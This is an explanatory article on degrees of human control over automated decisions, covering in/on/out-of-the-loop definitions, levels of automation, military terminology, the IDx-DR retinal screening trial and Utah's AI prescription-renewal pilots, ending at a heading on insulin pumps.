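# Degrees of human control over automated decisions in medicine, finance and infrastructure

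## What "in", "on" and "out of the loop" mean

Engineers, lawyers and regulators often sort automated systems by what a person does while the system runs. The loop is the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, works out a response and acts. A human is *in the loop* when an output takes effect only if a person contributes to it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by default but a person can stop it or override its output. A human is *out of the loop* when no person can intervene before an individual output takes effect.

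Three imaginary banks use the same software to assess an application for an €8,000 loan. At Bank A, the software looks up the applicant's income and payment history, computes a risk score and proposes a refusal. A loan officer is "in the loop" because the bank makes no decision until the officer confirms or rejects the proposal. If the officer is ill, the applicant hears nothing.

At Bank B, the officer is on the loop because the refusal goes out at six in the evening unless the officer removes it from the day's list first. If the officer is ill, the applicant still gets her refusal. At Bank C, the refusal reaches the applicant's phone two seconds after she applies. Staff read a sample of past refusals every month and sometimes change the score at which the software refuses, but people are out of the loop for this refusal because nobody could have stopped it.

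All three banks might turn down the same applicants. The labels describe who can do what and when, not how good the decisions are.

Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate fields. In aviation, the phrase refers to a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it refers to someone who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, to someone whose feedback is used to train a model. In the machine learning sense, Bank C could claim to have a human in the loop because a contractor once labelled old loan files.

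### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known ranking of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), while studying how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. Their table ran to three pages, but most later writers reproduce a condensed list. The version below roughly follows the one in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), with an added right-hand column.

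| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
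| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

Bank A is at level 5 and Bank B is at level 6. Bank C is at level 7 if its staff receive a report of every refusal, or level 8 if they have to ask for one.

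A single rank doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. At Bank A, the software fetches the payment history, computes the score and sends the letter once the officer has clicked. The officer only makes the choice, using information that the software gathered and weighed. "Human in the loop" accurately describes Bank A but leaves out who or what performs the other three functions.

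Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. A computer that narrows the options to a few (level 3) may hold more power than one that waits for approval (level 5), if the person has no other way of learning what the options were. They also point out that Sheridan and Verplank titled their table as a set of levels "for a single elemental decisive step", which users of the condensed list tend to forget. Level 10 meant full automation of one such step. Later researchers applied the scale to whole activities involving teams of people and machines, and Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

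Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race. Some could follow a road but could not handle traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous if its task is to drive the course, but fully autonomous if its task is to follow an empty road. A level of autonomy, like a loop label, therefore only makes sense for a machine with a stated task.

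### The vocabulary of weapons

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, and the US Department of Defense published competing terms for autonomy in weapons two days apart. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified weapons by the human's place in the loop. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. The Department's Directive 3000.09 used the terms "semi-autonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "autonomous".

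Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pairs the two sets of terms, but their boundaries differ. The Department calls both supervised and unsupervised weapons "autonomous", since both can select and attack targets without further input. Human Rights Watch applies "fully autonomous" to weapons with no human on the loop and to those that nominally have one but whose supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. An engineer could apply the Department's classification from a weapon's design, but applying Human Rights Watch's would require watching the operator at work.

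The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, renames the middle category "operator-supervised" and defines it by the operator's ability to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the main definition now says "operator" instead of "human operator". The change makes little difference, because the Department's glossary defines an operator as a person.

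Two details in the Department's glossary carry over to civilian systems. First, the Department classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous, even if it locks on to its target after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that it will find only targets an operator has selected. A person is therefore in the loop for choosing the target but doesn't need to do anything during the flight. Second, an operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general type, such as a model of tank, does not count as a selected group. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who approves the refusal of twenty named applicants has chosen cases, whereas approving the refusal of everybody below a certain score creates a rule that the software will apply to people the officer has never heard of.

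The vocabulary is still unsettled. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions are critical. A Spanish version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapon autonomy, so the 2023 definitions may not last. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan,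 2026), published the following month, begins by observing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Gates and overrides

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal one. Let *P* be a decision process, the activity from input to effect whose human control is in question, and let *H* be a person.

- *H* is in the loop with respect to *P* if and only if no run of *P* can effectively produce an output without *H*'s contribution.
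- *H* is on the loop with respect to *P* if and only if every default run of *P* produces an output, but there is a possible run in which *H* intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output, or the process itself.

A *default run* is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An *approval gate* is a step at which the process stops until a person approves. An *override* is a person's power to stop or change what the system would otherwise do.

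Levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale show the difference. If the officers at Bank A and Bank B are equally skilled, see the same screen, read the same file and agree with the proposed refusal, the applicant gets the same letter from both banks. Without the officers, Bank A would send no letter, while Bank B would still send it at six o'clock. On the scale, this is one more step up, like the step from 4 to 5. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role has changed in kind and that the scale doesn't show this change.

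Staff shortages are also easier to notice at Bank A than at Bank B. If half the officers at Bank A stay home, the queue grows. If the same happens at Bank B, the day looks normal, but fewer people check the refusals. Gates are not always safer, though, because an applicant who needs an answer by Friday may suffer more from a backlog than from a wrong refusal that she can contest.

A person who watches, agrees and does nothing is hard to classify. If the output needs her sign-off, Baum and Laux treat her as a gate, however routine the sign-off has become. If it does not, her silence made no causal difference to that output, although they add that her watching still matters because she would have stopped a faulty one. When she does step in, she becomes necessary to that result. An officer at Bank B who pulls a refusal from the list and grants the loan has decided that case as fully as any officer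 at Bank A, so the banks differ in the cases where the officer changes nothing.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement differently, by the number of "real" queries the machine puts to a person. It models the machine as an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory for a computer that can pause and query an outside source, in this case the person. A query is real only if different answers leave different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count. With no real queries, the person does "trivial monitoring". With exactly one, whose answer becomes the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". With more than one, the person and the machine are in an "involved interaction". The paper's example is a route planner, which may offer the driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring),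 offer several to choose from (endpoint action), or consult the driver at every stage, from where and when to travel to the number of stops (involved interaction).

Suppose the officer at Bank A can release or block the proposed refusal but cannot grant the loan. Chiodo and colleagues would call her work trivial monitoring, which they liken to being *on* the loop with only the power to stop. But Baum and Laux would place her *in* the loop, because no letter goes out unless she releases it.

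The causal test is more practical for a first classification because it only requires finding out what happens when nobody responds. Chiodo and colleagues concede that their types are difficult to identify in a working system. But their distinction helps identify a limit on the officer's control that the causal test misses. Although her consent is necessary, she has no way to turn a wrong refusal into a loan.

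### Before, during and after

Baum and Laux sort overrides into three modes, according to when people correct the system. In the *synchronous* mode, a person can intervene before an individual output takes effect, as at Bank B. In the *asynchronous* mode, a person reviews past outputs and changes later ones, as Bank C's staff do with their monthly sample. In the *anticipatory* mode, people set bounds beforehand on what the system may do. Bank C might, for instance, forbid the software to refuse anyone who has banked there for ten years without a missed payment.

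A review is live in Baum and Laux's sense if it happens before anyone feels the effect of the decision, however long after the decision that is. If a bank holds all its refusals for a week and releases them only after a review, the review is live. A review one minute after the bank sends the letters is asynchronous.

The definition of the anticipatory mode also needs a limit, or every line of code would count as human control. Baum and Laux require that people set the bounds for a process already in service, with a particular use in mind. Most importantly, people must be able to inspect the results and revise the bounds, so a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design rather than human control.

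One machine can combine several of these arrangements. A car, for example, might change lanes only when the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It might pick its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. It might also brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react, so the driver cannot stop it. If she can adjust how sensitive the emergency braking is, perhaps within a legal range, she still has anticipatory control over it.

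Sources disagree on whether this kind of advance control counts as "on the loop". Baum and Laux say that it does. The US Department of Defense uses "operator-supervised" only for weapons whose operators can break off an engagement in progress. It also requires weapons to keep to the time limits and area that commanders intend, but it classes a weapon with such limits and no live override as autonomous. The European Union's expert group on AI used a fourth label, "human in command", in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Chiodo and colleagues describe it as people determining the high-level functioning of a system, which is close to advance control.

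The narrower military usage is more informative for people affected by a decision. An applicant wants to know whether somebody could have stopped *her* refusal, and the broader usage would put Bank B and Bank C under the same label. From here on, "on the loop" means live override only. The other two forms of control are *after-the-fact review* and *advance limits*. Where a system has only those, people are out of the loop for the individual output, though they may still control the system rather well. Baum and Laux expect advance control to remain workable for AI systems that act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for anyone to watch.

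### Why the position is not enough

A person may be in or on the loop and still have no effect on the decision. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the officer at Bank A may see a low score and confirm the refusal even though the file shows that the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name.

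The other reason goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge (1983) traced these ironies to designers' expectations and the tasks they leave to operators. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much of the work as possible, but still relies on an operator to take over when conditions become abnormal. By then, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise the point, the operator's skills and grasp of the situation have decayed because the machine has been doing the work that maintained them.

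Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Some looked for a remedy in the middle of the ten-level scale, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. Baum and Laux, who cite Bainbridge, warn against assuming that an override is less demanding for a person than a gate. The supervisor has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part.

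### Four questions

The distinctions so far reduce to four questions that one can put to any automated system.

1. What is the decision process?
2. What happens if the person does nothing?
3. Is the time to notice, decide and act shorter than the intervention window?
4. Does the person have the information and authority to change the outcome?

The decision process comes first because the other answers depend on it. If the process at Bank C runs from one application to one refusal, people are out of the loop. If it is the monthly setting of the refusal score, and the score cannot change unless a manager signs, then a person is in the loop. The bank could truthfully report either, so a classification is of little use until it includes where the process starts and where it ends. (For some systems, such as those that make continuous small adjustments, that is a hard problem in its own right.)

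If the person does nothing, a gate blocks the action, while an override lets it go ahead. A system that asks for approval but proceeds after ten minutes without an answer therefore has an override, even if the button on the screen is labelled "Approve". If the action goes ahead and nobody could have stopped it, the system has neither.

The third question applies mainly to overrides. The *intervention window* is the time between the first sign of a wrong output and the harm it does. For an override to work,

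time to notice + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

Suppose Bank B lists 300 refusals at four o'clock and sends the letters at six, with two officers on duty. They have 240 working minutes between them, or 48 seconds a file. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can check 48 files. The other 252 applicants are in the same position as Bank C's customers, although Bank B has a human on the loop by design. Human Rights Watch raised a similar problem with weapons in 2013, asking whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop systems could meet the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgment. A gate has no such deadline, since the process waits, but an officer with a long queue is still under pressure to click quickly.

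On the fourth question, Baum and Laux write that people need "the capacities, information, and authority" to make their position effective. Chiodo and colleagues cite a fuller list by Sterz and colleagues from 2024, in which the overseer must understand the system adequately and have the self-control to act on her own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The European Union's AI Act legally requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which is stricter than requiring someone to be in the right place. The loan officer, for example, needs to see the payment history as well as the score, and to be able to grant the loan without first asking a manager who counts how often she disagrees with the software.

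## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a doctor's decision

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorised IDx-DR. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and reports whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to look at the photographs, so the system handles patients roughly as Bank C handles loan applicants.

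IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Doctors can treat the disease best if they find it early, but Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR makes the test available in the primary care offices that these patients already visit.

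### From photograph to referral

A member of the office staff takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, an algorithm checks the focus, colour balance, exposure and field of view. If the pictures fail three times, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eyedrops and tries up to three more times.

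Once four pictures pass, separate detectors search them for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into one result for the patient, which states whether the machine detected "more than mild" disease. If the pictures never pass, the result is "insufficient quality".

The machine's threshold is "more than mild" disease because the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends different care above and below that level. People with no disease or mild disease should have another check in a year. Everyone else should have an examination and may need treatment.

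People are out of the loop if the decision process ends with the machine's answer, but if it extends to treatment, a person is in the loop for some patients. An eye specialist examines everyone who takes up a referral, so a false alarm reaches a person before it leads to treatment, while a missed case does not. The family doctor has the authority to overrule the machine and refer a patient it has cleared, but Abràmoff and colleagues note that primary care providers may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina themselves. Doctors who are not comfortable doing so lack the information to overrule the machine well.

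### What the trial found

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the data were final.

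Of the 819 people whose results the team could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the machine detected it in 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, the trial's *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom the test catches) was 87.2% and its *specificity* (the share of people without it whom the test clears) was 90.7%.

The machine's sensitivity and specificity both beat the targets that the company had discussed with the FDA, 85% and 82.5%. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, since the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the 85% target. Forty people lacked a completed expert grading. If the machine had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity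 would have been 80.7%.

Scaled to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, the trial's raw counts look like this.

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine refers the patient | 211 | 79 | 290 |
| Machine clears the patient | 31 | 679 | 710 |
| Total | 242 | 758 | 1,000 |

The 79 patients wrongly referred make an unnecessary trip to a specialist, who can correct the error. The 31 wrongly cleared get the same result as the 679 who really are clear, and no person looks at their photographs. A patient whom the machine clears has about a 1 in 23 chance of being one of the 31.

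An ordinary clinic should expect fewer cases than the trial had, because partway through the trial the team began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to have enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. Of the 500 analysed participants who joined without that selection, 97 (19%) had more than mild disease. At that rate, and with the same sensitivity, the machine would miss the disease in about 25 of every 1,000 patients.

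Most of the missed cases were not the most dangerous ones. The machine caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the experts also counted swelling visible only on the thickness scan. A patient whose disease is missed is due for another test in a year, but whatever caused the first miss may cause a second. If it does, the first sign of the mistake may be the patient's failing eyesight, when it is too late to intervene before the harm begins.

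A specialist looking at the same pictures might also notice other illnesses. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can point to glaucoma, and the machine cleared six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and the trial was too small to measure how often this matters.

A doctor would not necessarily have caught more. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same grading standard. Without the machine, a patient who would have skipped the specialist's appointment would not have been examined.

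### The device since 2018

Digital Diagnostics now sells IDx-DR under the name LumineticsCore. The system still gives its result during the visit and, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, also sends it directly to the patient's electronic record. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* states that the manufacturer reports installations in more than 1,000 clinics. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which the article calls exceptional. This arrangement fits the division of control, because the family doctor could hardly be held responsible for a reading that she did not make and could not check.

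The FDA cleared a competing system, EyeArt, in 2020. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of another competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. Digital Diagnostics has also funded a study of a successor, LumineticsGo, which uses a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The 2018 figures may therefore not apply to LumineticsGo.

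The best evidence for removing the specialist concerns access. In the randomised ACCESS trial, summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. The same article points out a drawback. A clinician who reads every picture supplies a correction whenever she disagrees with the software. Once she stops, the clinic loses those corrections and may not notice if the software starts doing worse on, say, pictures from a new camera.

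### Classes, grids and the right to check

American doctors bill for their work using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Since 2022, an appendix to the codes has sorted medical AI by the work it does on the doctor's behalf, as the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* explains. *Assistive* AI detects something relevant and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. *Augmentative* AI analyses or measures data, such as an electrocardiogram, and a doctor uses the result. *Autonomous* AI interprets the data and reaches a conclusion itself.

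The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* divides the autonomous class into three grades. The last column below adds the loop labels.

| Grade | What the AI does | What the doctor does | Position of the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Draws a conclusion and offers a diagnosis or treatment options | Must act to put them into effect | In the loop |
| II | Draws a conclusion and sets things in motion, with an alert and a chance to override | Can override, and sometimes must act | On the loop, or in it where she must act |
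| III | Draws a conclusion and starts managing the patient's care | Must take the initiative to contest it | On the loop if she can contest it in time, otherwise out |

The AMA classifies systems by who reaches the conclusion, so it calls a Grade I system autonomous even though nothing happens without the doctor, an arrangement like Bank A's. The loop labels depend instead on who could have stopped the result.

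The grades also fit results that lead to treatment better than results that find no disease. If LumineticsCore detects disease and the family doctor has to make the referral, the result is at grade I. If it detects nothing, the patient goes home and there is nothing to put into effect. The AMA revised the appendix in 2026, making the definitions more precise but keeping the three classes. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, criticizes the appendix for never explaining what the classification is for.

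Device regulators first consider the harm that a wrong output could do. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national authorities coordinate their rules, published a grid that categorizes medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output in the patient's care. The categories range from I, for software with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, for software with the greatest.

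| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that lists treatment options for a doctor informs clinical management, and software that picks out patients for further tests drives it. Retinopathy is plausibly a serious condition, since patients treated late can lose their sight. That would put IDx-DR in category III if its answer counts as a diagnosis and in category II if it only guides the referral. The grid has no separate entry for human review, so two programs with the same role fall into the same category even if a doctor checks every output of one and none of the other's.

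The FDA's rules on decision support look directly at whether a doctor can check. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

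1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the rule, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

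According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor with only thirty seconds to decide may be unable to use this information even if it is all on her screen. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is, and how automated the software is, when it judges whether a doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation.

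The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let doctors do. Software can still qualify if a doctor could check each recommendation but never does, so the exemption does not prevent automation bias, which also affects doctors who read medical images.

IDx-DR fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs, so it needed the FDA's permission. Utah has been testing a program that deals directly with patients, with no professional to review anything. Such a program would seem to fail the third and fourth criteria.

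### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers software that people can consult about their health. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* described the company's pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. A patient whose prescription is running out can ask the software for another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the fee as $4.

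State law normally reserves this decision for licensed people. In a contract signed in October 2025, Utah's AI policy office and its licensing division agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against Doctronic for 12 months, extendable once by up to 12 more. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes each step of a renewal. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician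 licensed in Utah.

Otherwise, the software asks the patient what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had the laboratory tests that the drug requires. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then applies clinical guidelines and, if they support a renewal, sends the prescription to her pharmacy.

Under limits set in advance, the software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only the 192 medicines and combinations on an attached list. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The list is broader than "routine" may suggest. Besides vitamins and hay fever tablets, it includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot excludes pain management drugs, but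 the contract lists a whole class of drugs for inflammation and pain, including ibuprofen and celecoxib.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The software must also refer cases to a doctor if they are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Pharmacists see a label identifying each AI renewal and can send any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

### From a gate to a sample

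The contract relaxes the doctors' control in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Doctor's position for one ordinary renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Out of the loop |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Out of the loop |

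Becker's Hospital Review instead gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would keep the approval requirement in place for much longer.

The biggest change between phases comes in phase two, when a doctor still reads every file but can no longer stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Her ability to prevent harm then depends on how quickly she reads the file, and the contract sets no deadline in hours or days. In phase three, a monthly review could find a mistaken 30-day renewal after the patient has taken all the tablets, and at least nine in ten renewals would not be included in that review.

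A pharmacist still has to dispense the medicine, so a person is in the loop in every phase if the process ends when the patient receives it, but nobody is in the loop after phase one if it ends when the software authorises the prescription. The pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose or combination, but she did not conduct the interview that the renewal is based on.

Relaxing control as evidence accumulates is sensible, but the contract measures progress by the number of patients. Doctronic must report how often the doctors agree with the software, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor and, later, how satisfied customers are. The contract sets no score that the software must reach before the next phase begins. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but nothing obliges it to act on bad results at a particular point.

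The samples are also small for detecting rare harms. If the doctors found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one patient in 83, by the usual 95% standard. Finding no serious error in 1,250 patients would lower that upper limit to roughly one in 400, but 1,000 of those patients would have received their prescriptions without a doctor's approval, so most of the evidence for removing the approval step would come from patients treated after it was removed.

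IDx-DR's developers, by contrast, tested a locked version against experts before any patient relied on it. Under Doctronic's proposal, the software would be updated regularly and trained on clinical outcomes, so the version used in phase three may differ from the one whose decisions the doctors checked in phase one.

### Who answers for a mistake

The contract makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring its system and preserves injured patients' right to sue the company. It also requires Doctronic to cover claims against the two state agencies. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

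A prescription still needs a named prescriber, so the licensing division agreed not to discipline a clinician who relied on the software and only lent her name to a renewal. A pharmacist could therefore receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never seen the patient or the file. Anyone who sees only the prescription could reasonably conclude that a human was involved in the decision.

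TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. Her concern is reasonable, because preserving the right to sue does not settle whether a court would treat the software as a doctor, a product or something else.

### Results and objections

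The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Where the doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

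Figures for the first five months came out in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who judged 31% of those referrals overcautious.

Out of 100 requests, the software would have renewed 6 or 7 that a doctor wanted to know more about. Those renewals would not necessarily have been errors, and many of the patients may have been safe. But the doctor's review before renewal made a difference in these cases, because in phase two the prescription would have gone out before the doctor could ask questions.

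The agreement rate is weaker evidence than the eye trial's sensitivity. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes the small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software had failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might have agreed with it because the doctor did not know about the symptom either. The Wisconsin readers, by contrast, worked from better pictures than the machine had and did not know its results. Utah has since begun an independent review.

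Many physicians object to the pilot's premise that renewal is routine. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the medicine is causing it. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned of serious risks without physician input. Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz claims that the AI makes more checks than a typical visit. If so, the software may well ask about the rash more reliably than a busy clinic does, but that would not show that it can interpret the answer. Doctronic found that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases, but these were urgent-care visits rather than renewals,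 so the result does not settle the question.

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation and that the software could not handle controlled substances or change treatments. The point about doctors addresses the board's concerns only for phase one, when its members had least to fear.

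The state also considered whether the software should have to consult the health record kept by the patient's regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access to that record with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair to Doctronic, since many clinicians also work from incomplete records. But a clinician who notices a gap can ring a colleague, whereas the software has to recognise the gap as a reason to pass the case on.

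### From renewing to prescribing

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah has meanwhile expanded its program to other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, with checks for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders, and Nolla Health will prescribe for mild to moderate acne. Clinicians will at first review August AI's and Nolla's prescriptions before they take effect, then move to reviewing them afterwards.

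The state seems to have learned from the first dispute. It has brought in outside evaluators, according to the title of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It also involved members of the licensing board in developing the acne pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla's is allowed to start patients on medicines they have never taken. Yet doctors will approve its prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, compared with 250 for Doctronic. The lower number is partly justified because the software can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. For roughly the next 500 patients, doctors will review each prescription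 after the software issues it. After that, Fadul said, oversight will become less rigorous.

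## Insulin pumps that set their own dose every few minutes

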